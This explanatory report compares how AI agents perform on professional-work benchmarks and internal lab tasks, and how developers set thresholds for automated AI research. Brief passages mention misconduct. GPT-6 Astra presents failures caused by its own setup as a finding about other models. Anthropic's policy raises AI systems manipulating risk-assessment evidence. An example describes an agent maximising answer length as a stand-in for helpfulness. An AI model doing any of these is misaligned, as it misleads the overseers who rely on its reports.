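The more recent scores are for Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5 respectively, and Fable 5's dates from July. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* gives a margin of error of 4.3 points for Argon's score, so that score is not clearly below the 84.2% that Mercor listed for Gemini 4 Carbon in late November. Mercor may have graded the GDPval work differently and has revised APEX-Agents, so neither of those two scores is directly comparable with the February figure above it.

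### Why the scores are so far apart

Task length explains less of the spread in scores than the table might suggest. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but did not have the highest score in February. The Remote Labor Index has the longest tasks and the lowest scores, but within that benchmark agents do no worse on long projects than on short ones.

File types probably matter more. Brand and Burnham link the low scores on the Remote Labor Index partly to AI models' general weakness with images, sound and video, and note that multimedia projects contain many fiddly details. A custom arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a list of instruments took a freelancer 30 hours. A model that writes good memos may still be unable to detect that the horns in such an arrangement are too loud.

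The benchmarks' makers also chose tasks differently. Mercor's experts revised tasks to make them harder for AI, and the Remote Labor Index left out kinds of writing that AI could already do. GDPval's makers aimed for a wide range of occupations and checked that each task seemed to need substantially more than five minutes. In APEX-Agents, agents also have to find the right files before they can start.

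The scoring method can more than double a result. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its acceptance rate for work by four earlier models roughly matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge accepted far more work than people did. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. The Center says this is because a judge has to operate professional software to inspect a 3D model properly, and current agents are poor at that.

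The grading standard also has a large effect on scores. On GDPval, the share of GPT-5's work that was usable seems to have been about twice the share that won its comparisons. But even if a more lenient grader tripled a score of 4%, the result would be only 12%, which would not close the gap with GDPval. Most of the gap seems to come from the work itself and the tools that agents had.

### Human time as a common scale

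Different kinds of work can be compared by how long tasks take a person. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated time horizons using existing results from nine benchmarks. Where it had separate scores for easy and hard tasks, it fitted the same type of curve as for its own suite. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its software tasks, then found the horizon that would produce that score.

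For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models of early 2025 had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. For operating websites and desktop software, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A fifty-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, performance on these tasks was almost two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, and its horizon doubled about every 20 months.

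These horizons are now old, and the approximate ones could be far off, especially for desktop software, where METR had only one benchmark and overall scores. Their growth is more informative than their exact lengths. METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential. But it warned that people tend to build benchmarks where they expect AI to improve soon, and that it had little data on fields with short horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

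The desktop tasks show that the time people need for a task can be a poor predictor of how hard it is for AI. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that people completed about 73% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%, yet AI systems could already find information quickly in texts that would take most people days to read. OSWorld's makers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, though clicking accurately takes a person almost no time.

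An hour of video editing can be much harder for an AI system than an hour of legal work. A lawyer may spend most of the hour reading contracts, which a model does in seconds, and the rest making a few judgements. An editor may spend it watching footage and making dozens of small cuts, each depending on what is on the screen. Suppose the legal work has 10 steps that an agent gets right 98% of the time, and the editing has 60 steps that it gets right 95% of the time. If any one mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent, the agent succeeds at the legal work about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰) and at the editing about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

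METR suggests that human time works as a measure when longer tasks contain more steps that all have to go right. Questions about videos lack this structure, since a question about an hour-long film may depend on only two or three moments. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor indicator of what the model could do. METR therefore recommends reporting the plain percentage in such cases. Even in METR's own suite, Nguyen and Fithian found almost no difference in difficulty between two-minute and 30-minute tasks.

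Price is no better as a substitute. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relationship between a job's price and the success of OpenAI's o1 model. Prices and hours also rank work differently. Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more than the average Remote Labor Index project, which takes a freelancer 29 hours.

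### Linking tests through the models that took them

Item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian used to check METR's horizons, offers a scale that does not depend on human time and can compare systems that took different tests. Its basic formula is

*P* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

*P* is the expected score, *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is the slope, which sets how quickly the expected score rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

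Suppose a test of price quotes has a difficulty of 1, a test of floor plans has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 2. Agent A, with an ability of 2, takes both. It should score σ(2), or 88%, on the quotes and σ(−2), or 12%, on the floor plans. Agent B takes only the quotes and scores 50%, so its ability is 1. Agent C takes only the floor plans and also scores 50%, so its ability is 3.

B and C got the same score on different tests, but the formula gives C a much higher ability. It predicts that C would get 98% on the quotes and B would get 2% on the floor plans. This comparison is possible because agent A took both tests, and its scores show how much harder the floor plans are. In practice, a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from many overlapping results.

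Under the formula, an agent that is equally able at everything could still produce the wide spread in the February scores, because the tests may differ in difficulty. With a slope of 2, an agent that scored 74% on one test would score 4% on another that was 2.1 units harder. A change in the order of models from one test to another is better evidence of uneven ability, because the order would stay the same if each model had a single ability number.

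In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They treated each benchmark's overall score as one result because many benchmarks do not publish results for individual questions. Epoch AI, where several of them work, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

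Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index.

| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Gains in percentage points cannot be compared between benchmarks, because the same ten-point improvement in a model adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Since February, the top score has risen by more than 50 percentage points on APEX-Agents and 12 on the Remote Labor Index, but this does not show that AI improved more than four times as fast at banking, consulting and law as at multimedia projects.

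The added ability needed for a 12-point gain also depends on a model's starting score. With any fixed slope, going from 4% to 16% takes about three times as much added ability as going from 50% to 62%, so the progress on the Remote Labor Index may be larger than it looks.

Ho and colleagues also converted the ability scores into METR's time horizons to make them easier to interpret. The conversion fits well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, whereas METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. But these are still hours of software work, so they can't be read as hours of law or video editing.

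### What a single ability number hides

A single ability number describes models poorly if some are better at code and others at images. Suppose two agents both have an overall ability of 2. The first has an ability of 3 at programming and 1 at visual work, and the second has the reverse. On a programming test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, we would predict a score of 50% for both from their overall ability. The first would score 88% and the second 12%, so a firm that relied on overall ability could easily choose the wrong agent.

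Real models show milder versions of this. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. In a related analysis that Ho and colleagues cite, Burnham found a second pattern in the scores beyond general ability. He called it "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

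Models rank in mostly the same order across different kinds of work, which is an argument for rating each with a single number. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares model rankings on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, where 1 means an identical order. Some of this agreement probably comes from comparing old models with new ones, since newer models are better at almost everything. The order could still vary among the few leading models that a buyer is choosing between.

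The index also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably favour mathematics and reasoning and cover only part of economically useful work. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence on the index without adding any evidence.

The single scale fits worst when it includes people. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and hardly better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore scores every model and every group of people on four abilities. It estimates how much each ability counts towards each benchmark, then names each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

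By this analysis, the best models of August 2026 were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average people but behind experts. They had just reached the level of the "Skilled Generalist", one of nine human groups, on agentic work, an ability defined largely by the Remote Labor Index and two other benchmarks. The fourth ability is measured by old question-and-answer tests that nobody has run on recent models, so its ranking of people above AI is weak evidence about those models.

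Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark behind these comparisons have a score. Getting a stable answer required assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six. In those four, the best models were still behind average people on abstract puzzles and close to overtaking every human group on agentic work. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well, so the data do not show which human level the models had reached.

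The four-ability formula also allows a strong skill to make up for a weak one. This is reasonable for a school exam, where good algebra can offset poor geometry in the total mark, but less so for a floor plan, where excellent arithmetic does not make up for a door in the wrong wall. The analysis included a formula in which a task needs every skill at once, but the calculation for it did not converge.

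### Rating what a task demands

Evaluators can rate what a task requires by examining the task itself, instead of working backwards from scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 18 scales for demands such as quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning and specialist knowledge. A language model applies written rubrics to give each question a level on every scale, and the set of levels is the question's demand profile. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

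A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a profile can predict success on a new task. Suppose an agent has an ability of 4 at quantitative reasoning, 2 at spatial reasoning and 4 at handling large amounts of material. Its chance of meeting each demand is σ(2(ability − demand)). If the task needs all three abilities, the chance of success is the product of the three chances.

| Task | Quantitative | Spatial | Material | Predicted success |
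|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price quote | 2 | 0 | 2 | 95% |
| Floor plan | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2% |
| Layout of equipment in a hospital room | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12% |

The agent has never attempted the hospital layout, but we can use its profile to predict that it will usually fail and to explain why. A time horizon would not show this if the layout takes a person no longer than the quote. Zhou and colleagues train a separate program instead of using this multiplication. The program learns from the demand profiles of past questions and whether a model answered them correctly, then estimates the chance of success on a new question.

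This approach comes closest to a common scale for different kinds of work, because a given level of spatial reasoning should mean the same in architecture as in surgery. The OECD's comparison of AI with occupations in nine domains has a similar aim but uses much broader ratings.

However, accurate predictions require accurate ratings. A model that rates a one-line brief may miss difficulties that the brief doesn't mention, as the OECD's experts may have done. A profile may also leave out a demand that matters, such as noticing that a client is unhappy. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on questions that language models answer in text. An agent working for hours must also recover from its own errors and operate software, so the method could predict performance well on questions but not on whole projects.

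### How well the tests cover occupations

A common scale can compare only the kinds of work that someone has tested. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang and colleagues matched 43 agent benchmarks (72,342 tasks) to 1,016 US occupations. They used a language model to assign a sample of the tasks to fields of work and to skills. Two people checked 90 examples and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

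Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the categories of work and 85.4% of the skills. These figures are generous, because a category counts as covered if even one task matches it. GDPval's 220 public tasks covered 47.8% of the work categories and 58.5% of the skills, which is high for a benchmark of its size.

Most of the tasks came from computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields that mainly involve digital work had very few:

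| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to developers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and check. The benchmarks mostly test skills in getting information and working with computers, and rarely test skills in dealing with other people. Many tasks are also narrower than real jobs, and 27% require only one skill.

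These gaps affect every scale built from benchmark results. An ability score based mostly on programming and reasoning can predict results on other programming and reasoning tests well but be of little use for predicting how an agent would manage a team. METR notes that the nine benchmarks in its own study hardly test the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

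### Comparisons that hold up

Two systems can be compared fairly when they attempt the same tasks with the same help and are judged by the same standard. Changing only the tasks can reverse the result. Mercor scores five models twice, once on GDPval's public tasks and once on its own extended version.

| Model | Public tasks | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
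| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 came last of the five models on the public tasks and first on the extended version. Each model scored 13 to 27 points lower on the extended version, while the five were within eight points of one another on either test. A gap between one model's public score and another's extended score would therefore mostly reflect the difference between the tests. The same is true of scores on the original and revised versions of APEX-Agents.

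Comparing one system's performance in two professions is harder, even within one benchmark. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists Fable 5 at 67.4% in law and 53.2% in investment banking. These figures appear to be the average share of criteria met, so they should not be compared with February's 30%, which counted only tasks where the answer met every criterion. The higher law score also doesn't show that Fable 5 is better at law than at banking, because the bankers may have written harder tasks or stricter criteria. Only scores for human lawyers and bankers on the same tasks could rule that out.

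GDPval uses professionals' own work as the reference point. If a model wins or ties 70% of comparisons with that work in one occupation and 40% in another, it is probably closer to the professional standard in the first. This conclusion assumes that the two groups of professionals were about equally good, and that graders in both occupations were equally strict and declared ties about equally often.

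An employer can make a narrower comparison without a common scale of difficulty. Suppose an agent works from the original briefs without human help, and experienced staff check all its work. They would send 90% of its price quotes and 60% of its insurance reports unchanged. If the firm requires 85%, the agent's performance is autonomous for quotes and limited for reports. The figures are comparable because both measure the share of work that staff would send unchanged, under the same conditions. They would not be comparable if the account manager had answered the agent's questions and the insurance supervisor had not.

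## Do test results carry over to judgement-heavy and everyday work?

An employer learns most from a test that uses its own briefs and lets its own staff judge the results. Epoch AI ran such a test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how those two models and four others did on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met Epoch's "employee standard", not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

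### Epoch's office tasks

In an earlier round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. The models had to find the context and use the tools that an employee would. Epoch marked the results against rubrics listing what it would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% meant it would be content to automate the task.

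Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it, so the models' performance was limited on all of them.

A score of 65% does not mean a model is 65% of the way to automation, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. Models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. GPT-6 Astra did carry out a pilot experiment on other AI models, but it set the limit on how much text they could process too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. With a fault like that, a model that answers correctly in 80% of the runs it can finish would appear to be right only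 62% of the time.

Fable 5.1 struggled more visibly with graphic design. It had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that requires judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why no model passed. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and the institute now partly automates that step in its daily work. In February, when Epoch's Anson Ho tried to hand his own job over to AI, it failed every task. AI has since moved some way towards doing at least one part of the institute's work autonomously, but a test that drops tasks once models can do them will not record such progress.

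The employee standard may also be higher than many employees reach in a first draft. In METR's study of code changes, maintainers accepted 68% of the human ones. Epoch could measure how much of the missing 35% is a gap between AI and people by marking its employees' first drafts with the same rubrics, without knowing who had written what. The test has only 11 tasks, all from one research institute, so it is weak evidence about work at a law firm or a design studio. Its main advantage is that the people who set the standard would also have to use the work.

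### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR has also begun to test work that a program cannot score. In one task in the 20 November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, the models had to score philosophical arguments.

METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The summary also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements are hard to reconcile if the bar was usefulness, but they could both be true if METR's bar was lower, so that a design could be sound enough to pass and still not be worth building.

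Designing an evaluation is hard because the designer has to pick an ability that matters, find tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, and choose a scoring method that an agent cannot cheat. Specialists also get this wrong. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The result would be easier to interpret if designs by people had been graded in the same way. Still, moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year suggests real improvement, even if the designs are not yet good enough to use.

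On the philosophical arguments, models fell short of human performance. In September, METR (2026) had used a similar task, testing Claude Opus 5.5 partly with LMCA, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Philosophy has no answer key, so a score on such a task measures agreement with other people's ratings. A model can lose marks because it misses a flaw in an argument or because it weighs a flaw differently from the raters. The comparison of safety research proposals in *TASTE* had the same difficulty, and the best model trailed the researchers there too. Neither result shows whether the models' judgement was poor or just unusual.

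Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. One reason is that METR can rerun an automatic test on every new model, but its researchers have to read each new set of designs, and their idea of a good design may change as they see more designs. They also cannot convert a verdict such as "borderline" into a doubling time.

### Tasks delegated inside AI companies

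AI companies can also study the tasks that their own employees give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and work under human direction is limited performance however long the task.

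Success rates rose in several categories of difficulty between January and July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so OpenAI was counting tasks as successes even when someone had stepped in. For tasks of that length, the success rate without help was less than half the total success rate.

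On 18 November, OpenAI published more data in a second post, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents now finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. If this figure includes tasks where someone stepped in, agents finish a smaller share alone. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

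The 46% is consistent with the claim about a research intern, because the definition of the intern includes no success rate. An agent can complete some tasks that take several days and still fail more than half of those that take three hours.

Google has released similar data in the model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam uses both companies' figures to estimate 80% horizons for work inside them. If METR's trend held, Naam projects, the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. These two horizons may not be directly comparable, because a company that counts any result its staff found helpful will report a longer horizon than one that counts only results they used unchanged.

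### Is the gap really 33-fold?

Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them, so horizons from METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in messy, real work. The ratios of 133 and 177 compare each company with the projected best model anywhere, so they may partly reflect another developer's lead. When Naam compares each company's figures with a projection for its own model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Naam could not do the same for Anthropic, which has published less of this data and had most of the key evidence redacted from an outside assessment, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

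Naam projected the horizons in the numerator of these ratios by converting a model's score on Epoch's capabilities index into a METR horizon; METR did not measure them. A ratio of 33 implies an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model, if the internal figure is the same 12 minutes. With the slope used in the earlier examples (*β* = 0.86), the 50% horizon would be about 33 hours. This is well beyond the 16 hours at which METR considered its older tasks unreliable, but close to the working week that recent reports give for the best models. The projection for the best model anywhere looks less plausible, because an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 134 hours, or more than three working weeks.

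The extrapolation therefore makes the 133-fold ratio less reliable, but it is probably not the main reason for the 33-fold one. Errors in METR's human times cannot account for the 33-fold ratio either. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3, and even that would reduce a 33-fold gap only to 14-fold.

The choice of an 80% success rate matters more. If OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their internal 50% horizon is probably between two and three hours. The projected 33 hours is 11 to 16 times as long, so comparing horizons at 50% instead of 80% removes at least half of the gap. This is because the agents' success rate inside OpenAI seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, from 80% at 12 minutes to just under half at about three hours. On METR's curve, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would have a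 50% horizon of only one hour.

Impossible tasks could produce this pattern, and critics have raised them as an objection to Naam's argument. An employee may ask an agent to find a bug that does not exist or to get a result the data cannot support. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of two hours on possible tasks, but 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible. Across all its tasks, its 50% horizon falls to about 6.6 hours and its 80% horizon to 24 minutes. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. METR's suite contains few impossible tasks, because most of its human times come from people who succeeded. To find out how much impossible tasks matter, OpenAI could ask researchers to attempt a sample of the tasks agents failed.

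The human times also come from people who differ in how well they know the project. METR's professionals are new to each one, so a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take them nine.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how much these differences could lower success rates. On METR's curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 33 hours would complete about 89% of tasks that take around three hours. That falls to about 76% if the same tasks would take a newcomer three times as long, and to about 65% if 15% of them are also impossible. OpenAI reports 46%, so a substantial gap would remain, and it would be wider if people had helped with some of the successes. Vaguer briefs, harder work or stricter standards than METR's would have to explain that gap.

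Naam's claim about growth is harder to answer than his point about the ratios. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. A constant difference between the two sets of tasks, such as a fixed share of impossible ones, would shorten the internal horizon without slowing its growth. However, employees' tasks, unlike METR's, change from one model to the next. As agents improve, researchers may hand over jobs they used to keep for themselves and assign harder three-hour tasks than before. Success rates could then stay almost flat while the agents became much more capable. Four months is also a short period, over which a doubling time of 3.6 months would predict growth of only about 2.2 times.

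The internal data are good evidence that a manager cannot use a METR horizon to predict how often an agent will complete the work that staff hand over. They do not show that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of 33, because METR measured different tasks. A direct test would run the same model on METR's tasks and a fixed sample of employees' tasks, time the same group of people on both sets, and apply the same rule about help throughout.

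### Researchers rate their own agents

The results from Epoch and OpenAI combine many kinds of research work, but a Chinese team has broken its own work down by type. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes how the team built a small language model from scratch with the help of AI agents. Each researcher directed a group of agents that processed data, ran experiments and helped with evaluation and deployment. The agents shared a scaffold of tested scripts, workflows and lessons from earlier debugging, so they started with context that most AI systems lack when they are tested.

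Nine core contributors rated the agents as more autonomous in experiments, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms. The design work still depended more on human judgement and direction.

One of the team's experiments helps explain the difference. Each layer of a language model can use all the preceding text or only a short stretch of it, which is faster. The team compared several mixtures of the two. With five short-range layers for every long-range one, the model processed 9,566 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on each chip, with a prediction error of 1.93. A three-to-one mixture reduced the error to 1.92 but was slightly slower, and the team chose five to one. An agent can run this comparison and measure speed and error, but those measurements alone don't determine whether an improvement of 0.01 is worth the lost speed, or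 which mixtures to test in the first place.

These ratings are weak evidence about how autonomous the agents were. The nine contributors were rating a way of working that they had built and that their paper presents as one of its achievements. Their opinions are also not independent, because they all worked on the same project. A low rating for design may also mean that researchers preferred to do the design themselves and seldom let an agent try, in which case it would reflect what agents were allowed to do rather than what they could do.

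The order of the ratings is more believable than how high they are. General enthusiasm for agents would raise every rating, but would not by itself put experiments above design. Epoch's staff, who judged finished work rather than recalling how it had gone, also found that models were better at well-defined tasks than open-ended ones.

### Possible causes of the gap

Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model when its output passes a check, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm. A program can test code in seconds, but a laboratory may need months to learn whether it chose a good research direction. Benchmark designers also look for tasks that are easy to check automatically, so the tasks that are easiest to train on are the most likely to appear in a test. As a result, scores can rise faster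 than ability at other work.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this explanation. The study compared trends on four measures and found strong evidence of faster progress on three: the capabilities index, METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Models trained to reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify.

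The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning problems in WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although a program marks those problems too. Automatic checking alone is therefore not enough to produce acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

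Missing context is another likely cause. An employee knows what the last client complained about, which data the team distrusts and why an earlier attempt failed, but seldom writes any of it in a brief. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when its prompts left out this kind of context. But more context would not have solved every problem at Epoch. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of the house style but failed to draw the right lesson from them and made a cluttered chart.

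In some tasks, nobody has specified what a good result would be, so the agent has to decide. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Such a mistake can spoil a project even if every later step is correct. For instance, an agent trying to make a chatbot more helpful might measure helpfulness by answer length and then efficiently make the answers longer. Most benchmarks cannot reveal this weakness because they specify the measure in advance.

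GPT-6 Astra misread the evidence in its pilot experiment, and neither slow feedback nor missing context fully explains the mistake. The empty answers arrived as soon as the runs ended, and the agent had set the limit that caused them, so it had what it needed to find the fault. An experienced researcher who saw a fifth of the runs come back blank would usually suspect the set-up first.

Such a mistake also shows why checking can take so much work. The agent's conclusion about the models' abilities was plausible, and a reviewer had to look at the runs to discover that it was wrong. Checking a new evaluation thoroughly can mean building it and trying it on several models, which may take longer than designing it.

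Whether an agent's work is worth having depends partly on how long it takes to check. By the formula that Patwardhan and colleagues used for GDPval, an agent that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks saves time only if instructing it and reviewing its work take less than 46% of three hours, or about 83 minutes. Reviewing a data-processing script with good tests might take five minutes, but a careful review of a research plan could easily take all 83, and the agent would then save no time even if it succeeded just as often.

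## How do AI developers decide that a threshold of autonomous work has been crossed?

When an agent does part of a research project, a person usually sees its work before the next stage begins. An agent that does the whole project removes that check, and if the project improves AI systems, the next agent may arrive sooner and be more capable. For this reason, some AI developers have set capability thresholds for AI research, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add safety measures.

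Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, gives two reasons for concern. Faster AI research could lead to other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, before anyone has prepared for them. By then, AI systems might also be doing much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, so people would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence.

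### What the thresholds measure

Developers define these thresholds by how much AI helps researchers, by whether it could replace them, or by how fast AI improves overall.

| Developer and threshold | Definition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Help |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Replacement or overall progress |
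| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Overall progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Replacement |
| Anthropic, first route | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Replacement |
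| Anthropic, second route | AI progress is twice as fast, and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase | Overall progress |

OpenAI's definitions come from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic's took effect in July 2026. The dates matter because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July.

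Only the replacement thresholds require agents to work autonomously. A company could reach OpenAI's High threshold, or double its pace of progress, with agents that people direct and correct throughout.

Earlier versions of these frameworks set different thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic's replacement threshold was the ability to do all the work of one entry-level remote researcher, and it now covers the entire research staff. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, grouped self-improvement with an AI system's ability to copy itself and acquire resources, in a category called model autonomy.

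Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at different companies. OpenAI says it will not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks, and that a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. Anthropic lists security and monitoring projects it plans to complete. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not promise to follow them on its own.

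### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Developers describe a new model's abilities and risks in a document called a system card. Anthropic had to address both routes to the threshold in its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, which includes a summary of an outside evaluation by METR.

METR tested an early version of the model on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained form of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It also had Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR (2026) concluded that the model was substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought this unlikely.

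For its evaluation of the previous model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic and answers to questions about the model's capabilities and the controls on it. METR's own testing lasted ten business days and included Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Most of the evidence therefore came from the company being evaluated. Anthropic could also edit METR's summaries of both evaluations, but METR approved the final text.

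According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations were beginning to saturate, meaning that they had become too easy to register improvements. The company still believed that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident than before. A model that fails half of a set of research tasks probably cannot replace the research staff, but a near-perfect score does not show how far a model's ability extends, which is also a problem with METR's time horizons.

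For its February risk report, Anthropic also surveyed employees about their use of its models. In a review of that report, METR (2026) said the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In another survey, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median participant reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure.

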